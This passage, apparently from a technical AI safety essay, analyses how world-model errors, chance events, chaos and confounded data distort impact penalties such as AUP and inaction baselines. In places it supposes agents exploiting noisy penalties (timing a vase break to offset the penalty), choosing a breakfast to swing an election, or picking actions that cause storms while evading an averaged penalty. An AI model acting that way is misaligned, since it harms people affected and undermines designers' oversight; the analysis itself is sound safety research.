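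Noise also makes harmful actions harder to distinguish from harmless ones. An action with a true effect of s has a mean absolute penalty of about 1.17s, only 0.37s more than an action with no effect. Once the true effect is several times s, the noise adds almost nothing to the mean penalty.

How large s is depends on how much error the branches share. If the error on each branch has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

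s = σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

With uncorrelated errors, a harmless action has a mean absolute penalty of 1.13σ. With a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.36σ. If the agent instead observed the outcome of its action and valued it perfectly, only the baseline error would remain, and the mean penalty would be 0.80σ. Predicting both branches is therefore more accurate than observing the outcome only if the correlation is above 0.5. With observed outcomes, doing nothing would also have a mean penalty of 0.80σ instead of zero.

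The correlation probably varies by action. A neural network is likely to make similar errors in predicting the outcomes of a step to the left and a no-op, because the two outcomes look almost the same. It may make a different error about a smashed vase, which looks less like the no-op outcome. If so, the errors cancel best for actions that change little, as they did for walking past the vase.

*Look Back* describes a way to make the branches share more, by inferring which random event would explain the step the agent observed and reusing that event to predict the result of another action. It proves that if the model is wrong only about how often such events happen, and each outcome corresponds to exactly one event, the error cancels. The counterfactuals are then exact for one causal account that fits the environment's behavior, but other accounts may fit equally well and give different counterfactuals.

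### When the error changes what the agent does

A wrong penalty does no damage if the agent would have chosen the same action under the correct one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks as safest or which plans count as feasible. The vase errors meet this definition when they give breaking the vase a lower penalty than leaving it alone.

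The action gap, the difference in score between the best action and the second best, determines how large an error must be to change the decision. If each score can be wrong by up to Λ, the best action may score Λ too low while the second best scores Λ too high. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes that errors of this size can therefore change the chosen action only where the gap is at most 2Λ.

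Suppose walking through the vase saves time worth a reward of 1, and λ is 0.5 with no scaling. The correct penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the agent goes around. If the model underestimates the baseline by x and makes the same error when predicting the result of going around, the penalty for going around is still 0, but the penalty for breaking the vase falls to 0.5 × (4 − x). The agent then breaks the vase if x is above 2. Raising λ would keep the agent going around at larger values of x, but it would also increase the false penalties on harmless actions.

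The gaps between actions' values are often small when an agent acts many times a second. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues argue in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) that widening the gap protects the choice of action against errors in estimated values, and that this may be crucial in systems such as video games that run on a fine time scale. The stepwise baseline has the same problem, because an action lasting a fraction of a second changes attainable utility very little compared with a no-op, but the errors in the two estimates don't necessarily shrink with the length of the step. The penalty may then be mostly noise. This is a good argument for estimating Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) directly, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggested.

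### A second route through the scale

A baseline error also changes the scale that divides the AUP penalty in *Conservative Agency*. If a single goal has a value of 6 after the action and 10 after the no-op, the scaled penalty should be 4/10, or 0.40. Underestimating the baseline by 2 lowers the penalty to 2/8, or 0.25, while overestimating it by 2 raises the penalty to 6/12, or 0.50.

In this example the scale dampens the error. Dividing by the correct value of 10 would have given 0.20 and 0.60, which are further from 0.40. For an action that increases attainable utility, the scale amplifies the error instead:

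| Predicted value of the no-op (true value 10) | Action lowers the value to 6 | Action raises the value to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

An overestimate of 2 therefore removes more than half of the penalty for gaining ability, which is the kind of effect a penalty on power is meant to discourage.

Errors shared by both branches cancel in the difference but still change the scale. If the model underestimates both branches by 2, the difference is still 4, but the scaled penalty is 4/8, or 0.50. If it overestimates both by 2, the penalty is 4/12, or 0.33. With 30 goals, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in the scale, so the scale is distorted mainly when the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic about all of them.

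Turner and colleagues mention dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. That scale would itself be a difference between two predictions, so it would be mostly noise if the mild action has hardly any true effect. This seems worse than dividing by a large total.

### How accurate the values must be

Turner and colleagues' Lemma 1, a step in their proof that the AUP penalty converges, also bounds the error in the penalty. If there are n auxiliary goals and every learned Q-value is within ε/(2n) of its true value, the penalty before scaling is within ε of the true penalty. This is because the penalty depends on 2n estimates, one per branch for each goal, and taking an absolute value never enlarges an error.

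To keep the error in a penalty summed over 30 goals within an ε of 1, every Q-value must be accurate to within 1/60. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the default discount factor of 0.996, Q-values can be as high as 250, so the allowed error can be as small as one part in 15,000. The requirement is this strict because an error of 1 is small for a sum over 30 goals. The average penalty per goal can be wrong by at most twice the largest error in any Q-value.

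The factor of two comes from assuming that the errors in the two branches always go in opposite directions, so they add instead of cancelling. In the vase example, the bound allows an error of 8 in the penalty when each value is off by up to 4, while the actual errors were 0 and 4.

Their proof for the scaled penalty contains a similar bound. Let C be the smallest scale in any state and M the largest sum of scale and penalty. If the model's penalty and scale are each within δ of the truth, and δ is below C, the error in the agent's reward is less than

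λ · (M/C) · δ/(C − δ)

This grows without limit as δ approaches C. The scaled penalty is therefore least reliable in states where the agent could achieve very little by doing nothing, because a small error there is large relative to the scale.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Lemma 1 starts from errors in the Q-values. If the agent computes these values with a world model, small errors in predicting single steps can add up to large errors in the Q-values. The stepwise baseline also has this problem, because even after a single no-op the agent must use the model to estimate how much it could achieve over the whole future.

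Mistakes accumulate partly because the model uses each predicted state as the input for its next prediction. Suppose the model is wrong by at most ε at each step, and passing through the model multiplies an existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the error in a predicted rollout can grow roughly as Lᴴ, where H is the number of steps and L is the most that a difference between two states can be multiplied by in one step. With a one-step error of ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the upper bound on the error is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L is below 1, differences shrink at each step, and the error stays bounded however long the rollout is.

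The design of the model considerably affects how its errors grow. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) measured errors over long rollouts in 18 setups. In 16 of them, the errors clearly exploded unless the networks used layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network to a standard size. But errors that don't explode can still be too large for a penalty, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known remedy eliminates the accumulation of errors.

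The standard result about the effect on value is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for a step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, added up over all next states. Then for any policy and any starting state,

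error in value ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ · ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The proof considers one step at a time. The model can be wrong about the immediate reward by ε_R. It can also put ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, which changes the expected value by at most ε_T/2 times the full range of values, 1/(1 − γ). The same errors can occur at every later step, discounted by γ each time. Summing over all steps divides the total by 1 − γ, so the ε_T term has (1 − γ)² in its denominator.

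Because the lemma holds for every policy, it also bounds the error in attainable utility. In AUP the designer supplies the auxiliary rewards, so ε_R is zero. This removes the slower-growing term and leaves the one that grows with the square of the horizon.

At a discount factor of 0.996, the bound is very loose. If ε_T is 0.01, it allows an error of 311, although no value can exceed 250. The proof assumes that the model misplaces another 0.5% of the probability at every step, without limit, and over a long horizon this adds up to more than 100%. But probability that is already in the wrong place can't be misplaced again. Lobel and Parr instead track the share that is still in the right place, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε_T/2 per step. This gives

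error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Setting | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 20 steps, no discounting | 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| γ = 0.996 | 250 | 311 | 139 |

The older bound is useful only for short horizons. A designer could shorten the horizon by lowering γ, but Turner and colleagues found that a low γ leads to a large penalty just for moving, because attainable utility then depends mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. On their crate-pushing test, a γ of 0.996 worked best.

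Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible, and the example can be applied to the vase. Suppose a goal pays 1 per step while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. The vase will never fall if left alone, so the true value of leaving it alone is 250. A model that gives it a 0.5% chance of falling at each step predicts a value of only 111. If the agent walks past the vase, the predictions for both branches are too low by 139, so the errors cancel. If it smashes the vase, the true loss is 250, but the measured loss is 111.

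AUP's scale corrects this only because the broken vase has a value of zero, which makes the scaled penalty 1 in both cases (111/111 and 250/250). If the goal still gives a reward of 0.6 per step after the vase breaks, in the same ratio as the original values of 10 and 6, the scaled penalty should be 0.40, but the model's predictions give 0.23.

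## Chance events and chaotic environments

Even a perfect world model gives only the probability of each outcome of the no-op. It doesn't determine which outcome to use as the baseline when the agent did something else, so the designer has to choose how to handle chance events. The inaction branch can share the random events of the real branch, or the model can sample new ones for it. The designer can also compare the two branches as probability distributions, without pairing individual outcomes.

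### A person who sometimes knocks over a vase

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem in an appendix to their 2020 paper. A person walks into a room where there is an agent, and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person is going to knock it over, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. They conclude that the baseline should be one specific course of events, in which the person either was or wasn't going to hit the vase, rather than an average over both.

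Suppose the penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in one branch and intact in the other. The expected penalty is then the chance that the branches differ. If the designer compares distributions instead, the penalty is the gap between the two probabilities of a broken vase.

When the agent does something harmless, such as watering a plant, the penalty is 0 if both branches share the same chance events, because a person who stumbles in one branch also stumbles in the other. If the events are drawn separately for each branch, the vase breaks in only one of them with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The two branches have identical distributions of outcomes, so the gap between the distributions is 0.

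If the agent blocks the person's way, the vase never breaks in the real branch but still breaks 10% of the time in the inaction branch. All three comparisons then give 0.10.

| What the agent does | Shared events | Fresh draws | Gap between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmless | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Blocks the person | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase on purpose | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
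| Blocks the person, but breaks the vase by accident 10% of the time | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

With fresh draws, the penalty for interfering is smaller than the penalty for watering the plant. It is also smaller than the penalty for doing nothing if the model makes a fresh draw for the no-op too. A decrease-only penalty has the same problem, since it is 0.09 for the harmless action and zero for blocking the person.

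When chance events are drawn afresh in each branch, the agent is penalized for differences that are due only to chance. If the vase breaks with probability p in the inaction branch and q in the real one, the penalty is p + q − 2pq. This is lowest when the agent makes sure the vase survives if p is below one half, and when it makes sure the vase breaks if p is above one half. For example, if the person would break the vase 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.48 for leaving them alone and 0.40 for smashing the vase. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes in a footnote that, in general, the stepwise penalty mixes impact with the randomness of the environment in a world with chance.

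Comparing distributions avoids this but fails in the last row of the table. In that row, the agent has stopped someone from entering, and in 9% of cases it breaks a vase that would have survived. The two effects cancel in the probabilities, so the penalty counts neither.

Existing methods make different comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward samples the next states of the real agent and the reference agent separately, which amounts to fresh draws. Their proof that the reward creates no incentive to interfere covers only deterministic environments. AUP compares expected values, so it behaves more like a comparison of distributions. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 if the vase survives. Its Q-value is 0.9 for the no-op, for watering the plant, and for blocking the person with a 10% chance of breaking the vase in the process, so the AUP penalty for that goal is 0 in all three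 cases.

### Why shared events need a causal model

Using the same chance events in both branches gives a sensible result in every row. In a simulator, the designer can do this by running both branches from the same random seed, the number that determines all the program's random draws. This can fail if the agent's action uses an extra draw, because every later event then gets a different random number. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to condition on the seed outside a simulator.

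Outside a simulator, the agent has to infer the random events from what it observed. This requires a structural causal model, which expresses each outcome as a deterministic function of its causes and a noise variable U that contains all the chance:

next state = f(state, action, U)

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe how to compute a counterfactual from such a model, using three steps that Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the agent waters the plant and the vase breaks:

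1. **Abduction:** The agent infers the value of U from what happened. In this case, the person was going to stumble.
2. **Action:** The agent replaces watering the plant with the no-op.
3. **Prediction:** The agent applies f again with the same U. The vase breaks in this branch too, so the penalty is 0.

The difficulty is in knowing f. An ordinary world model gives only the probabilities of the next state after each action, and many different functions produce the same probabilities. They differ in the coupling, meaning which outcomes of one action go with which outcomes of the other. Let x be the chance that the vase breaks in both branches. Since it breaks 10% of the time in each,

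chance that the branches differ = 0.2 − 2x

and x can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The chance that the branches differ can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. If the person stumbles regardless of what the agent does, x is 0.1 and the branches never differ. If the two outcomes are independent, x is 0.01, which gives the 0.18 of fresh draws.

For an example where x is 0, suppose the person takes one of ten equally likely paths through the room. If the agent stands still, the person hits the vase on path 1. If the agent waters the plant, the person has to step around the agent and hits the vase on path 2 instead. The vase breaks 10% of the time either way, but the agent's choice changes whether it breaks on two of the ten paths.

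Experiments on the two actions can't distinguish these cases, because each run shows what happens after only one of them. A million runs with watering and a million without would each give a breakage rate of 10%, whatever the value of x. Recording the person's path would help, but the same problem would remain for any randomness that the path doesn't explain.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for the whole range of counterfactual probabilities that fit a given model. Without further assumptions, if the agent waters the plant and sees the vase break, the chance that it would have broken anyway is anywhere from 0 to 1. If the vase survives, the chance that it would otherwise have broken is anywhere from 0 to 0.11. The ranges widen as the world becomes more random. Their average width was 0.100 in one version of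 a gridworld and 0.646 in a more random version.

Neither end of the range works as a penalty in the vase example. The upper end penalizes watering the plant by 0.20 and blocking the person by 0.10, so it favors interference even more than fresh draws do. The lower end equals the gap between the distributions, so it again misses the agent that blocks the person and sometimes breaks the vase.

The range grows further if the probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives bounds for models that give each probability as an interval. In the vase example, if the agent knows only that the breakage rate is between 5% and 15% after each action, the chance that the branches differ could be as high as 0.30.

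### Choosing a coupling with the Gumbel-max model

A designer can assume a particular coupling instead of working with a range. Oberst and Sontag show how arbitrary this can be. One can sample an outcome by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the outcomes' probabilities, then picking a random point. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. If outcome 2 occurred, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, the same point gives outcome 3 if the segments are in numerical order, but outcome 4 if the last two are swapped. Both orders give the same probabilities, so the counterfactual differs only because of an arbitrary choice of order.

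They propose the Gumbel-max model as a more principled choice. It gives each possible outcome j its own random number gⱼ and selects

the outcome j with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of j and gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), with uⱼ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This procedure reproduces the probabilities exactly. To find a counterfactual, the agent samples values of gⱼ that are consistent with the observed outcome, replaces the probabilities with those of the no-op, and checks which outcome now has the largest total.

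The model satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action can lead to j instead only if it multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example with four outcomes, this rules out a switch from 2 to 3, because outcome 3 becomes less likely while the probability of outcome 2 stays the same. For the vase, watering the plant leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the outcome stays the same and the penalty is 0.

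This is the right answer for a harmless action, but it depends on attaching the noise to outcomes rather than to their causes. If the agent blocks the person but itself breaks the vase 10% of the time, the probabilities again match those of the no-op. The Gumbel-max model then implies that any vase the agent breaks would have broken anyway. Like a comparison of distributions, it misses both the break the agent prevents and the one it causes. The penalty depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. If "broken by the person" and "broken by the agent" are separate outcomes, the model gives a 16% chance that the vase breaks in only one branch, close to the 18% for independent events.

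Data can't show whether the assumption is correct, because the Gumbel-max model predicts the same experimental results as every other model with the same probabilities. Lally and colleagues object that its counterfactuals can be unintuitive. In one of their examples, the observed step could have led to a certain state but didn't, yet the model raises the probability of reaching that state by another route from 0.60 to 0.65. They add an assumption that rules out this increase, so the probability stays at 0.60.

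In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use a different assumption, called noise monotonicity. It is also compatible with any transition probabilities and restricts only the counterfactuals, so no record of observed transitions could refute it. Under this assumption, they estimate that a simulated patient whose treatment failed would have had an 82% chance of success if a clinician had overridden an AI's recommendation at one step.

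A coupling also can't correct a poor world model. Oberst and Sontag learned a model from 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. Their counterfactual estimates favored a new treatment policy that performed worse than the original policy when they ran it in the simulator.

The Gumbel-max model still seems a reasonable default for events outside the agent's influence, such as a person's stumble, if the designer separately lists the damage the agent causes.

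### Why chaos makes every action look large

In the vase example, sharing random events works because watering the plant doesn't affect whether the person stumbles. In a chaotic system, almost any action eventually affects almost everything. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts a 1972 talk in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted that errors in forecasts of large storms double about every three days. A disturbance growing at this rate becomes about 1,000 times larger in a month and a million times larger in two. So even with every random event shared, a robot that takes one step ends up with different weather from one that stands still.

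Suppose the state includes 1,000 independent weather-like details, each equally likely to turn out either way, and each difference from the baseline adds 1 to the penalty. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0. Once the disturbance from any action has spread, about half of the details differ, so a harmless action has a penalty of about 500 and one that also breaks a vase has a penalty of about 501. The penalty for harmless actions varies with a standard deviation of about 16, so an agent that can predict these details could easily offset the extra point for the vase by breaking it a second earlier or later.

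Lindner and colleagues call the result an inaction incentive. If the weight λ is small enough to let the agent act, the penalty may no longer prevent real side effects, because it doesn't distinguish them from chaotic changes. They consider this problem most serious when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which the agent needs for most tasks. Sensitivity to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, matters less because the agent can usually complete its tasks without that action.

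They also argue that better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent that can't forecast next month's rain isn't penalized for changing it, but one with a powerful physics engine might foresee which towns its step will leave dry, and the penalty would count each of them. Making the agent worse at prediction isn't a good solution, because it needs to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects.

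*The Power of Intelligence* points out that uncertainty about a chaotic system grows exponentially, so even an arbitrarily intelligent predictor can eventually no longer predict its state. To foresee how taking a step will change the weather, an agent would have to measure the atmosphere with errors smaller than the disturbance the step causes. If its errors are 1,000 times larger than the disturbance and both double every three days, its forecast becomes useless about a month before the step has a visible effect.

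The argument about better prediction is therefore strongest for systems whose exact state the agent can know, such as games and simulations. In the real atmosphere, a penalty that compares single simulated futures is the greater danger, because those futures differ even when the agent knows little about the atmosphere's state.

A learned model may also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how far the two branches diverge. According to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, Selz and Craig found that AI weather models failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. A baseline from such a model would give the agent less reason to stay inactive, but only because of the model's error.

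### Coarse features

One proposed solution is to describe the world in less detail. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does this with a list of variables that leaves out details such as whether the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. The designer has to choose variables that the AI's mere operation doesn't noticeably change. For example, the AI's own electricity consumption is unsuitable, but a whole region's consumption may work if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

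In the example with 1,000 details, the designer could replace the details with the share of towns where it rains. This share would typically differ by only about 2 percentage points between two branches, so a broken vase would stand out if the state still recorded it separately. But the designer would have to know that the vase matters and the rain in a particular town doesn't, and an impact penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

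Lindner and colleagues also argue that some small disturbances grow until they change even coarse features, such as a region's weather. They add that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse they are. They conclude that the deviation measure has to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane, which requires some notion of which effects are bad.

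### Comparing probabilities

Comparing probabilities deals with chaos more directly. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. In the example, each weather detail has a probability of 50% in both branches, so the weather adds no penalty, while the penalty for the vase is still 1. As of 2021, they knew of no impact penalty that implemented the idea.

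*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) had already introduced a similar comparison as a test, the side-effect score for the SafeLife game. After an episode ends, the game runs for 1,000 more steps from the agent's final state and, separately, for 1,000 steps from the state that inaction would have led to. The score compares how often each type of cell occupies each location in the two runs. It uses the earth-mover distance, which measures how much material has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. The score stays low if the agent disturbs a random pattern that soon regrows, because these frequencies recover, but it rises if the agent destroys a fragile oscillating pattern, because they change permanently.

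Because of sampling noise, two inaction runs in levels with random events differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy that particular test.

The method also assumes that one long run visits the range of states that chance could have produced. This is reasonable for most patterns in SafeLife, which either settle down or keep regrowing, but it fails for the vase, which stays broken for all 1,000 steps once the person has knocked it over. Each run then records a single random outcome, so the method compares independent random outcomes and the agent has the same incentive to interfere. A designer would need many separate runs to estimate the 10%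 probability.

It is also difficult to choose a measure of distance between distributions. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite in their setup because "the AI was switched on" is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other. Comparing summaries such as means and variances avoids this problem, but an AI might reshape the world completely and still produce similar summaries.

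The designer must also decide which disturbances to average over. If the agent knows the exact state of a deterministic system, each distribution shrinks to a single future, and the penalty again includes all the chaotic differences between futures. To prevent this, the designer has to calculate the penalty without using some of what the agent knows.

But a penalty that ignores the agent's knowledge can miss deliberate steering. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a voter whose vote will decide an election and depends on whether they get apricots or biscuits. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many small things could have changed the result of such a close election. That seems right if the AI chooses the breakfast for other reasons, but an AI that could predict the vote might choose the breakfast to get the result it wants.

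A penalty that averages over disturbances for a fixed list of actions would miss the influence an agent gains by observing conditions before it acts. Suppose an agent has ten harmless-looking actions, and each would cause a storm in a different, independent 10% of weather conditions. Averaged over the weather, each action has a 10% chance of causing a storm. If inaction has the same chance, the penalty is 0. But an agent that observes the weather and picks an action that will cause a storm, when there is one, could cause a storm 65% of the time.

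Armstrong and Levinstein's own comparison, between worlds with and without the AI, would count this because the comparison includes how the AI chooses its actions. The AI would then have to predict its own choices.

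## Bias from scarce and selective data about inaction

In the vase examples, the agent's model had the right probabilities, such as the 10% chance that the person breaks the vase while the agent stands still. A learned model has to estimate that 10% from experience of standing still. Random exploration includes plenty of no-ops, but once an agent has learned its task, it does nothing only when waiting helps, so its data on inaction are scarce and come from unusual situations.

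### A small share of the data

An inaction rollout depends on what happens after several no-ops in a row, and such runs can be rare in the agent's data. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being a no-op, a million steps contain about 10,000 no-ops but only about one run of three.

A good average score can hide large errors about inaction. Let ε be the model's root-mean-square error over all recorded steps, and p the share of those steps that are no-ops. In the worst case the model is perfect on every other action, and its error on no-ops is

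ε/√p

This is 2.2 times ε if p is 20% and 10 times ε if p is 1%. In the second case, a model with an overall error of 0.1 could be off by 1 whenever it predicts a baseline.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, apply similar reasoning to models that generate a video of an action's predicted results. They bound a planner's regret, the value it loses by not taking the best action. The main term in the bound is the model's error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the training data cover the relevant actions. They use these two quantities to test whether to trust a decision. In a simulated task of pushing objects across a table, decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The realism of the video did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. In one case, a sharp video showed a robot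 arm reaching its target with an action that fails in reality, while a blurred video with a ghostly arm led to the best action available.

Generating more videos per action averages out noise but does not remove the bias. Giving rare actions more weight in training helps if the data contain a few examples of them, but as Kim and colleagues point out, there is nothing to reweight if the data contain none.

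### What a model predicts when it lacks data

A model will forecast the result of a no-op even in a state where it has no record of one. One common default is that nothing changes, which Krakovna and colleagues built into their record of past no-ops. Learned models can acquire the same default without anyone choosing it. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tested video models on processes that should continue while something blocks the view or the light is off. In general-purpose video generators, the process often stopped or became incoherent. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) found similar failures across several families of models, and increasing model size did not fix them. One model's score for the state of objects when they came back into view fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as its size increased from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

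These tests concern change that nobody is watching rather than change that nobody causes, but a baseline depends on the same skill of predicting what the world does by itself. On the sushi belt, a model without this skill predicts that the dish will stay where it is, so it overestimates the baseline for every goal that needs the dish. It underestimates the baseline for goals that benefit from change, such as picking fruit that is still ripening.

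*CLAW* (2026) shows how this default can get into the definition of the no-op itself. Its model infers a code for each action from the difference between two video frames, so it can't distinguish what the agent did from what the environment did. In the game Crafter, which has a day-night cycle, real no-ops were further from the model's typical no-op when the light changed than when it stayed the same. The model's representation of a no-op is therefore biased toward cases where nothing in the environment changes.

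A model may also predict whatever usually follows in that state and ignore the action it receives as input. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain why training doesn't prevent this. If π(a | s) is the probability that the recorded policy takes action a in state s, the records show

P(next state | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(next state | s, a)

Where the policy nearly always takes the same action, a model can fit this mixture almost perfectly without using the action at all.

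For an impact penalty, this is a worse failure than assuming that nothing changes. In the earlier example, the goal is worth 10 with an intact vase and 6 with a broken one. If the agent walks through the vase in 99% of the episodes in which it meets one, a model that ignores the action predicts 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 10 = 6.04 both for walking through the vase and for doing nothing, so the penalty is 0 instead of 4. The more regularly an agent causes some damage, the higher the probability its model assigns to that damage happening anyway.

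Nam and colleagues found signs of this in models trained on expert demonstrations. They kept a recorded state fixed, varied the action, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed least where the expert's goal left little choice of action. They also tested the models on eight new tasks that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. In tasks involving contact with objects, prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when the models received the exact positions of everything. Errors grew far less for movement through free space. A no-op may be one of the easier cases to predict because the agent touches nothing new, unless doing nothing means letting go of something it was holding.

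Robot world models have a related bias toward predicting success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to show a failed attempt to lift a milk carton but generated a clean lift. The paper attributes the error to training data in which most attempts succeed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the bias on 484 action sequences that had failed in simulation. A model with extra training on the standard data predicted success for 80% of them.

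Neither study tested no-ops. If the bias extends to no-ops, the model would predict that the carton rises even if the robot stands still, and that the usual side effects of a successful lift occur too. The baseline would then include the agent's own effects, which would again make the penalty too small.

### When the recorded no-ops are unrepresentative

Even a large number of no-ops can mislead if they come from the wrong moments. Consider a robot that looks after a greenhouse. When it does nothing for an hour, the wind breaks a pane in 2% of calm hours and 30% of stormy ones. Calm and stormy hours are equally common, so the true rate of damage under inaction is

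0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

But the robot has work to do in a storm, so 90% of its recorded no-ops fell in calm hours. If the model's inputs leave out the weather, it learns

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

The weather is a confounder because it affects both whether the robot does nothing and whether a pane breaks, so the records mix its effect on breakage with the effect of inaction.

Now suppose that lowering the shutters every hour, whatever the weather, brings the damage to 10%. That removes 6 percentage points of damage, but the model measures it as adding 5.2. The result depends on when the recorded no-ops took place:

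| Share of recorded no-ops in calm hours | Damage the model predicts under inaction | Measured effect of lowering the shutters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | +8 points |
| 90% | 4.8% | +5.2 points |
| 50% (representative) | 16% | −6 points |
| 10% | 27.2% | −17.2 points |

Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the panes are intact and 0 otherwise. The no-op's true value is 0.84, but the model predicts 0.952, a baseline error of +0.112. A decrease-only penalty for lowering the shutters should be 0 but is 0.052, which gives the robot a reason to leave them up. An absolute penalty should be 0.06 and is also 0.052. A designer who checked only the size of the absolute penalty would find it nearly right, even though the model wrongly predicts that lowering the shutters makes the panes less likely to stay intact.

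Collecting ten times as many no-ops in the same pattern would only make the 4.8% more precise.

The last row of the table describes a robot that stops whenever the wind gets dangerous. Its model overestimates the damage from doing nothing, which can make a harmful action look beneficial. An action that raises the damage to 20% adds 4 points, but the model measures it as removing 7.2. An impact penalty might itself encourage this stopping pattern, because AUP never penalizes the no-op, and an agent may choose it just where its other actions look risky. If an agent instead waits when all is well, its model makes inaction look better than it is. Competent agents seem more likely to have this second bias, since they act when action is needed.

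A model whose inputs include the weather can learn the 2% and 30% rates separately and weight them correctly. But only 10 of the 100 no-ops took place in storms, and an estimate of the 30% rate from 10 cases has a standard error of about 14 points. If none had taken place in storms, the data would be compatible with any overall rate from 1% to 51%.

Confounding occurs only if something that influenced the recorded choices is missing from the model's inputs. An agent that chose all its no-ops using only what its model also receives therefore avoids it. The problem arises when the records come from people or from an earlier system with better sensors. It can also arise inside a single agent, because many world models compress what they observe. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose safely.

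### Observing inaction and choosing it

The 4.8% is a correct answer to a different question. It is the rate of damage in hours when the robot happens to be idle, and anyone who sees the robot idle can infer that the weather is probably calm. A baseline needs the rate that would follow if the robot did nothing regardless of the weather. Causal notation marks such a choice with "do":

P(damage | ∅) = 4.8%

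P(damage | do(∅)) = 16%

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that a sequence model can confuse the two when it generates its own actions. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a record, as language models do. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from records that don't include what the expert knew. In those records the opened box always contains the prize, so the model predicts the expert's results perfectly.

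When the model then has to choose without any information about the prize, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opened, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. To apply this rule, the system also has to know the causal structure, such as whether somebody placed the prize before or after the choice.

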